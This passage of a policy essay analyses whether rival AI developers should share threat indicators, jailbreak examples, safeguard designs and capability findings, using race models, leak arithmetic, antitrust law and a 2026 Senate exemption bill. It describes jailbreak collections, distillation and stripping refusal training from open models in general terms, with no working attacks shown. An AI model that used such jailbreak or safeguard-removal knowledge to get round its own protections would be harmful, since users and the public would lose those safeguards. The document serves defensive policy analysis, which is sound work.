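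| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If they draw level, both deploy the most powerful version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once. | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once. | 6% |

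Safety research that cuts the risk from 22% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because neither state is willing to wait any longer. Further improvements reduce the danger, since the states are already deploying as boldly as they can, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

This is less likely to happen between bitter enemies. They are more willing to deploy their most powerful versions whatever the risk, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce risk without an offsetting increase. (In the model, greater enmity never reduces the overall risk and often raises it.) Sharing safety data may therefore be more likely to backfire between developers that are on good enough terms to do it.

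Stafford and colleagues suggest that it's sometimes better to share safety work only once it can reduce the risk substantially, or to work on making the less powerful version safer, though they don't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret. That advice might suit a new safeguard design, but it would be useless for an account name that loses half its value in three days. One account name is also very unlikely to change a decision about releasing a model.

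The model describes states and weapons, so it fits companies only loosely. A developer that releases a dangerous AI model can lose customers or end up in court long before that model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's pause is still a fairly close example of a decision that depends on safety, because better filters would let the company release its models sooner. Even then, the overall risk could fall, and customers would get a useful product. The table's warning applies to a filter that improves just enough to justify a release but still leaves a lot of risk.

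Sharing can also reduce risk by helping a laggard catch up. When enmity is high and even the laggard's technology has a good chance of winning, the laggard gambles on it. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this. People who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Most participants have presumably never had to decide whether to release a frontier model, but the results suggest that a leak from leader to laggard isn't always bad for the public.

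### Knowing where rivals stand

A rival can use findings about dangerous capabilities to tell how far ahead or behind it is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), that knowledge can itself make a disaster more likely.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, so e again measures how much a team minds losing. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

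When everyone's capabilities are public, the best team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. This is the highest level that still deters the second-best team from taking more risk to overtake it. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A team that doesn't know the lead is so small has less reason to reduce safety.

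These are the chances of a disaster with two teams, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when developers know no one's capabilities, including their own, but they can't choose this because they test their own models. That leaves the bottom two rows, and which is safer depends on the race. Rivals are safer not knowing each other's capabilities when they care a great deal about losing and skill counts for a lot. If they care less about losing and cutting corners gives a big advantage, knowing each other's capabilities makes them safer.

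Real developers may also misjudge how capable their rivals are, which the teams in this model never do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite research in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which increases the risk. A competitor that learns it is far behind may give up. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one, but the German programme was far behind. Sharing accurate capability data might sometimes ease a race that began with a false belief about a rival's progress.

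The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom, but that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, but if they all pause for the same time, their order doesn't change. Each needs a way to tell whether the others have paused.

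Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data and proposed common limits, based on loss and other measures, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Within two weeks, two close rivals had voluntarily and publicly shared information about their capabilities in the hope of slowing down together.

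A limit on pretraining loss alone would be easy to get around. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned in its reply that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", and that its loss would presumably make it look less capable than it was. They still think a limit would do some good, though less than other proposals.

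Some of those proposals reveal less to rivals. One is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use its newest model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. To check that the developer is waiting, someone has to see how it uses its models, but that person needn't work for a competitor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like these from inside the company. If the evaluators told rivals only whether Anthropic had kept to an agreed limit, rivals wouldn't learn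 how close behind them it was.

Developers could also attach conditions to the safety work they share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being ahead is large, these pacts hold only if the gap between the two is moderate. A might give B its new safeguards on condition that B doesn't release a stronger model until an evaluator has tested it. This would keep B from using the whole safety gain to move faster. Amodei warns that some ways of coordinating on pace are legally difficult and would need government support.

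### When rank matters more than profit

So far, A has cared only about its own profit, and B's success has mattered only through its effect on A's sales. But a developer might also want to be ahead as an end in itself, or because it believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will shape what happens next. Suppose each developer values an arrangement at its own gain minus λ (lambda) times its rival's gain. A developer cares only about its own profit when λ is 0, and only about the difference between the two gains when λ is 1.

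An equal swap of narrow items, which was worth 3 to each developer in the two-developer model, is now worth 3(1 − λ). Giving an item for nothing, which lowered A's payoff by 2 and raised B's by 5, now counts as a loss of 2 + 5λ for A. The last column of the table shows how likely a developer must be to catch a cheating partner each month for honest sharing to be worthwhile, assuming a 90% chance that the exchange will still be worth having the next month.

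| λ | Value of an equal swap | Value of giving one item for nothing | Monthly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −2 | 7.4% |
| 0.25 | +2.25 | −3.25 | 16% |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −4.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | −5.75 | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | −7 | No chance is high enough |

For any λ below 1, an equal swap is still better than nothing. It just becomes much harder to sustain, because a developer that takes its rival's item and sends nothing back now enjoys the rival's loss as well as its own gain. (In general, the chance of detection has to be at least (2 + 5λ)(1 − δ) / 3(1 − λ)δ, where δ is the chance that the exchange is still worth having next month.)

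Competition is a bigger obstacle to unequal arrangements, because a developer will refuse any arrangement that helps its rival more than 1/λ times as much as itself. If λ is 0.5, A will turn down a deal that gives it 1 and B 4, even though both would gain. Payments can correct the imbalance, but at the same λ the range of acceptable prices for a narrow item shrinks from 2–5 to 3–4.

With more than two developers, caring about rank can be a reason to share. Suppose six of twelve developers swap items and gain 3 each, while the other six gain nothing. A member that subtracts the average gain of its 11 rivals from its own, with λ at 1, still has a net gain of about 1.6. But it will want the group to stay small, because each new member reduces its advantage.

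Nobody has measured λ for a frontier developer, and it is hard to infer from developers' behaviour. Anthropic's six-week delay seems to show that its λ is well below 1, or that it values safety enough to outweigh rank. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (probably a slight underestimate), because Anthropic's other research continues, so it may have given up less of its lead than the six weeks suggest. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic does the right thing to its own disadvantage only some of the time.

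OpenAI's decision to publish its loss data also suggests a λ below 1, since Pachocki thought the benefits of shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors. In redacting METR's assessment, Anthropic withheld evidence about risk from the public to avoid helping rivals. This might suggest a high λ, but a company with no interest in rank would also hide information that could cost it sales. The race experiment is similarly ambiguous, because a player who is behind may gamble for the winner's reward without caring how the other player does.

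λ probably also depends on who the rival is. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, a concern that presumably doesn't extend to OpenAI. American developers may therefore share fairly freely with each other while treating anything that helps a Chinese developer as a loss.

### Which data are most exposed

The ratings below are judgements, ordered from the kind of data least exposed to competition over capabilities to the most exposed. The last column matters more as λ rises, because developers that care more about rank object more to one-sided exchanges.

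| Kind of data | Could it teach capability? | Could it erase a product lead? | Could it speed up the race? | How one-sided is the exchange likely to be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of threat actors | Hardly | Hardly | No | Not very, if each developer bans many accounts |
| Jailbreak examples | A little | A little | Rarely | Moderately, if one developer's safeguards are stronger |
| Flagged conversations | Yes, through the model's answers | Somewhat, by showing what customers do | Somewhat, through distillation | Quite, because a stronger model's answers are worth more |
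| Safeguard designs | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, by allowing earlier release | Very |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, by revealing progress | Very, because the leader usually has them first |

Indicators and jailbreaks are relatively safe to share with competitors, partly because they contain little information. An account name reveals nothing about A's engineering. A jailbreak can show how to get more out of a model, especially if it works by splitting a task into steps, but A can leave out the harmful answer and any description of how good it was. Flagged conversations are riskier to share because they include the model's answers, which A could delete first.

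Safeguard designs vary too much for a single row to cover. Few customers would choose a model for its classifier against nerve agents, so A could share that design without losing many sales. A classifier that reduces false refusals in everyday programming does attract customers, so A will probably keep it private. Sharing the nerve-agent classifier could still speed up a rival's release, so it's the better candidate for a deal in which the recipient promises to wait for an outside test before releasing.

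Findings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share safely, and they may also be the most important. If developer A finds a dangerous capability in its model, developer B needs to know before releasing a similar model, but B doesn't need A's transcripts, scores or release date. An evaluator that works with both developers could run the relevant test on B's model and tell B about the danger only if the test shows that B's model has the same capability.

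## Consumers, excluded developers and antitrust law

A developer can refuse to join an exchange that would leave it worse off, but its users, companies outside the exchange and the people whom attackers target don't have that choice. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, gives customers and outside companies some protection. It does much less for people who lose their privacy, lose their accounts by mistake or are harmed because a collection of jailbreaks leaks, so the rules of the exchange have to address those harms.

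### Users who lose privacy or access

When one developer sends another a flagged conversation, it creates another copy that the user can't control. In November 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. Courts can make similar orders against any company that holds relevant records, and hackers can break into any company's systems, so each extra copy makes it more likely that strangers will read a private conversation.

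B rarely needs the user's own words, so A can repeat the jailbreak from a test account and send B that transcript, which contains nothing about a customer. This doesn't work for indicators of threat actors, because their purpose is to identify someone.

Companies sometimes ban innocent users. In 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google treated them as child abuse and closed his account. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to reopen the account, as the New York Times reported in 2022. He could still open an account with another company. If Google had shared his details and its rivals had banned him automatically, he would have lost access to their services too.

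Suppose a million people each use the models of three developers, and each developer wrongly bans one user in 10,000 every year. If the errors are independent, almost nobody loses access to all three. If each developer copies the others' bans, about 300 people do. If each investigates for itself and rejects nine in ten of the mistaken reports, only about 3 people lose all three, though another 54 lose two. (Real errors are not independent, because the same innocent but odd behaviour could alarm all three developers.)

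British banks have long handled this problem through Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. Members can file a marker against someone they believe has committed fraud, which may stay on file for six years. Cifas requires evidence good enough to take to the police, and under its rules members should not reject an applicant because of a marker alone. A marker can still make it very hard to open a bank account, but the person can see the record, dispute it and take the complaint to an ombudsman.

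AI developers could copy most of this, with a much shorter expiry date. If account names stop being useful within days or weeks, deleting them after a month would reduce protection only slightly and would limit how long a mistake lasts. A developer that reverses a ban should also have to tell everyone who received the indicator. Appeals are harder to design, because any explanation detailed enough to help an innocent user would also reveal to an attacker how he was detected. A reviewer at the exchange could look at the evidence without showing it to the user, but the user would have to trust the reviewer.

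### Developers outside the exchange

Small companies face two barriers to joining an exchange. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security, points out that the Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, and that startups have fewer lawyers to review any collaboration they might arrange themselves.

An outside developer, C, doesn't get the members' warnings and may also face the attackers they block. Suppose members A and B stop 100 attackers, 60 of them try C instead, and 45 succeed there. The public is better off because 55 attacks have failed, but C has 45 new attackers. If C also received the warnings and could then stop two-thirds of those 45, only 15 attacks would continue, so leaving C out harms the public as well as C.

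Warnings are less useful to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Schnabel and Crane note that the classifiers around a hosted model don't restrict a downloaded one, and that users can cheaply remove its refusal training by fine-tuning it. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A warning would help the developer most before release, when it can still test for a dangerous capability and decide whether to publish the model.

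Attackers who move to open models also limit how much the exchange can achieve. Schnabel and Crane report that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between closed and open models in cyber capabilities at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. An attacker blocked by every closed developer can therefore expect a free substitute for today's best models within a few months. Blocking him still gives defenders time to fix their software, but how much that helps depends on how quickly they fix it.

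An exchange could admit developers on published criteria and charge them according to their size. But every new member could leak jailbreaks, and some might join mainly to collect attacks on their rivals. It would be safer for an intermediary to test each jailbreak on non-members' models and warn only the developers it affects. Those developers would need staff to act on the warning, since a company that answers reports of universal jailbreaks with an automated reply wouldn't benefit much from receiving more of them.

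### When the shared collection leaks

Since 2008, Microsoft has given security companies early details of flaws in its software, so that they can prepare defences before attackers study the fixes. In 2012, it expelled one of them, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking confidential details of a flaw in Windows. The leak happened even though the programme was selective and its members had signed confidentiality agreements.

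The damage can be severe. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

Developers can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, so if every member has already blocked a jailbreak, its publication does them little harm. But it could do a lot of harm to the public and to developers outside the exchange, which might learn about the jailbreak only when attackers start using it.

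The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If each organisation that holds the collection has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, seven copies (one for each of the Forum's six members and one for the Forum itself) give a 13% chance of at least one leak. If each jailbreak goes only to its finder, the intermediary and one affected developer, its chance of leaking falls to about 6%. If all three also delete it after a month, the chance is about 0.5%.

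Deleting everything would prevent developers from rerunning old jailbreaks on new models. The intermediary could keep one copy and run those tests itself, which would bring the annual risk for each jailbreak to a little over 2%. It should also warn affected outsiders before adding a jailbreak to that permanent collection, since they have the most to lose if it leaks.

### What US law lets rivals tell each other

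Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons.

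Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. They consider what the companies share and how the industry is structured, because a few large rivals can coordinate more easily than many small ones. They are most suspicious of exchanges about current or future prices, costs and production plans, particularly if the information is recent, secret and specific to one company. For AI developers, this would include planned prices, release dates, available computing capacity and the names of customers they are competing to win. The suspicion is reasonable because firms can raise profits at customers' expense even when they share data on only some customers.

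Good threat data are also recent, secret and specific, but an attacker's network address doesn't reveal what A plans to charge. Findings about dangerous capabilities and flagged conversations from business customers are riskier, because they may reveal A's release plans or who its customers are. Removing those details protects the developers from antitrust claims as well as from leakage.

A 1925 US Supreme Court case involved an exchange quite similar to sharing misuse data. Cement makers told each other about builders who abused fixed-price contracts by ordering cement for the same job from several suppliers, and shared lists of customers who were behind on payments. The court found no violation, partly because the companies had not agreed how to treat anyone on the lists. Developers should therefore share a signal and then each decide what to do about the user. An agreement to ban the same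 people would look more like a boycott.

Antitrust law gives excluded developers some protection too. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative for office-supply shops did not automatically break the law by expelling a member. Exclusion is more likely to be illegal if the group has market power or controls something that rivals need to compete. An exchange of jailbreaks might meet that description if governments began requiring strong safeguards before release and only members could easily build them.

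A company unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2000, the department gave the Electric Power Research Institute a favourable letter about a programme for exchanging information on cyber threats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing antitrust law, issues similar advisory opinions. Schnabel and Crane object that both procedures often take months. That would be too slow for a single urgent jailbreak, but the Forum could request one letter covering its whole exchange and then send each item without delay.

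Even a favourable letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. Felstead mentions possible class actions, triple damages and cases by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement.

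A small legal risk can stop a worthwhile exchange. In the two-developer model, legal risk is part of the leakage cost. Suppose sharing a narrow item creates a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the giver 500. The item's leakage cost rises from 1 to 6, and an even swap that was worth 3 to each developer now leaves each 2 worse off. If clearer law cut the chance of a lawsuit to 0.1%, the swap would be worth 2.5 to each.

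### The 2015 exemption and the European rules

Companies had the same fears about sharing data on cyberattacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of this kind. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. Schnabel and Crane think that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal but that it made the law far clearer.

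The Act protects computer systems, so it covers only some misuse data. If hackers attack A's servers, A can share the hackers' network addresses under the exemption. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't threaten any computer system, so sharing it probably isn't exempt.

The exemption is also temporary. Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and let it lapse in October 2025. It revived the Act the following month, then extended it through September 2026. After that, companies will lose the exemption unless Congress renews the Act again.

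European competition law similarly restricts agreements between rivals, and the European Commission treats exchanges of future prices or production plans as particularly serious. In 2006, the European Court of Justice considered a Spanish register through which lenders shared borrowers' credit records. It held that such a register doesn't generally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the data don't identify the lenders, and every lender has access on equal terms. The Forum's exchange would probably have trouble meeting the conditions on market concentration and equal access.

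European law can permit an exchange that restricts competition if consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The court held that consumers as a whole have to benefit, even if some borrowers lose out. This test is weaker than Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's requirement that no consumer lose.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, European developers must also have a legal basis for sharing personal data. Preventing fraud or protecting a network can qualify, but only if the sharing is necessary and the person's own interests don't outweigh it. Sharing an account name that A has linked to an attack is much easier to justify than sharing a month of conversations.

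### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) in July 2026. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but it would cover much more.

The bill exempts exchanges of information or assistance that relate to six kinds of risk:

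- Theft, distillation or hostile use of an AI model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
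- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above.
- Vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of those risks or benefits one of the four countries.

The list leaves out much of the misuse that developers have reported. This is a judgement based on the list's wording, since no court has interpreted it.

| What developers might share | Does the list cover it? |
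|---|---|
| A jailbreak that gets help with a nerve agent | Yes |
| The methods of an Iranian malware developer | Probably, as an offensive cyber weapon |
| Accounts that a private Chinese company used for distillation | Perhaps, if the state directs the company or the copying creates another listed risk |
| Accounts from a Cambodian romance-scam network | No |
| Political tweets that an operator wrote in bulk for Kenya | No |

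A "no" doesn't make the exchange illegal. It means that ordinary antitrust law applies, as it does to the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme.

The companies must also act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action can serve other ends. A swap of raw logs would therefore be hard to defend if the recipient's product team also wanted them. A developer that sells jailbreaks to its rivals might also have trouble, because it would have to show that earning money was only an insubstantial part of its purpose.

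A recipient has the exemption only if it uses the material for a permitted purpose and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. The giver doesn't lose its own protection if the recipient breaks these conditions. A company that claims the exemption in a lawsuit has to prove that it more likely than not met the tests of good faith and exclusive purpose. So the bill wouldn't prevent lawsuits or spare developers the cost of defending themselves, but it would give them a strong reason to keep records that an auditor could check.

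The clause on exchanging information excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an exchange that violates antitrust law, even if it meets both tests, by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase the listed security risks overall. No similar provision covers an exchange that reduces those risks but leaves consumers worse off.

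The bill doesn't protect the other people an exchange might harm. Unlike the 2015 Act, it has no rule about removing personal information. It also provides no appeal for a user whom several companies have banned. Smaller developers could use the exemption among themselves, but members of an existing exchange wouldn't have to let them in. The exemption covers only antitrust law, so privacy law and the developers' contracts with customers would still apply.

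Schiff and Banks first tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment appears in the Congressional Record for July 13, 2026, and the Senate set it aside for possible later consideration. That year's defence bill was unusually contentious. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's. Schiff and Banks introduced their separate bill on July 23.

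Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). It is unclear whether the exemption survived the later negotiations. The House's December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill, so any exemption in it was not yet law.

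### Agreeing to slow down

Sharing threat data and agreeing to slow development both involve rivals talking privately about danger, but the law treats them very differently. Suppose developer A tells developer B about a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, and B independently decides to postpone a release. The two have made no agreement about output. They would have made one if A had agreed to hold back its own model as long as B did the same. A lawsuit from September 2026 concerns this kind of agreement.

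Felstead thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, which would make it illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and most of the victims would be outsiders.

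The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low, but little stops one of them from carrying on. A binding promise with inspections and penalties would work better, but it would give a plaintiff clear evidence of an agreement between competitors. Contracts between each developer and a shared auditor fall somewhere in between.

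A separate clause in the Senate bill would allow such agreements, letting companies coordinate to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a listed risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need the department's approval, and the clause sets no waiting period. The notice would be confidential, so customers might not find out why a product was late.

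Only these agreements require notice. A developer could share a jailbreak without telling the government, but if B agreed to postpone a release in return for A's safeguards, the two would probably have to notify the department. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, describes the duty as applying to "any coordinated action", which is broader than the bill's wording.

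The clause on delay became broader between the July 13 amendment and the bill. The amendment protected exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a strategy for delay, while the bill protects the agreement to delay itself. The list of excluded conduct, which includes price-fixing and boycotts, applies only to the clause on sharing information. Companies that agreed to a delay would still have to satisfy the exclusive-purpose test, but a delay can raise prices even if the companies never discuss them, because customers have fewer new models to choose from.

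Schnabel and Crane offer two reasons to allow coordinated delays. If every US developer at first released its strongest models only to trusted partners, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to distil them. Restrictions by one developer would achieve little if a rival offered a similar model to everybody. Developers might also want to give the government more than 30 days to test a model but fear losing ground to rivals that didn't. Felstead suggests instead that Congress require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Developers obeying such a law would not be conspiring with their competitors, but he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

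### Whether sharing needs an exemption

Much of the debate about an exemption is about slowing down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" because a company's "moat" is whatever protects it from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

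These are serious objections to letting the largest developers decide together when to release new products, but weaker objections to sharing a banned attacker's network address. The administration promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it evidently doesn't oppose all cooperation.

The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were also answering a question about slowing or coordinating releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, and another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber didn't name the experts or say how many there were, so the results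 are more a collection of expert arguments than a poll.

OpenAI has said that no waiver is needed, and some evidence supports this for narrow exchanges of threat data. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without a special exemption, and the cement case suggests that courts can accept companies warning each other about dishonest customers.

The case for a safe harbour is that lawyers advise caution even when the law would probably permit an exchange. According to a March 2026 Lawfare article, the perception of possible enforcement alone can deter cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says this can happen even when the collaboration is demonstrably beneficial. The best specific evidence is Meserole's testimony to Congress, quoted by Schnabel and Crane. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing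 how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

Schnabel and Crane go further, writing that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. That is hard to reconcile with reports that three of them were sharing information to detect it. Schnabel and Crane also have a stake in the bill, since their Law Reform Institute advised its sponsors. But they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation, and an exemption wouldn't change either.

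Guidance that explicitly permits narrow exchanges of threat data would be a sensible start, because the agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress. If companies still feared private lawsuits, Congress could pass the bill's information-sharing clause without the clause on delays. Leaving out the delay clause would remove most of the critics' objections, although Congress would still need to add protections for users' privacy.

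An exemption would also test the developers' explanation that they share so little because of legal risk. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told the office of Sen. Jim Banks that once companies can coordinate without that risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".
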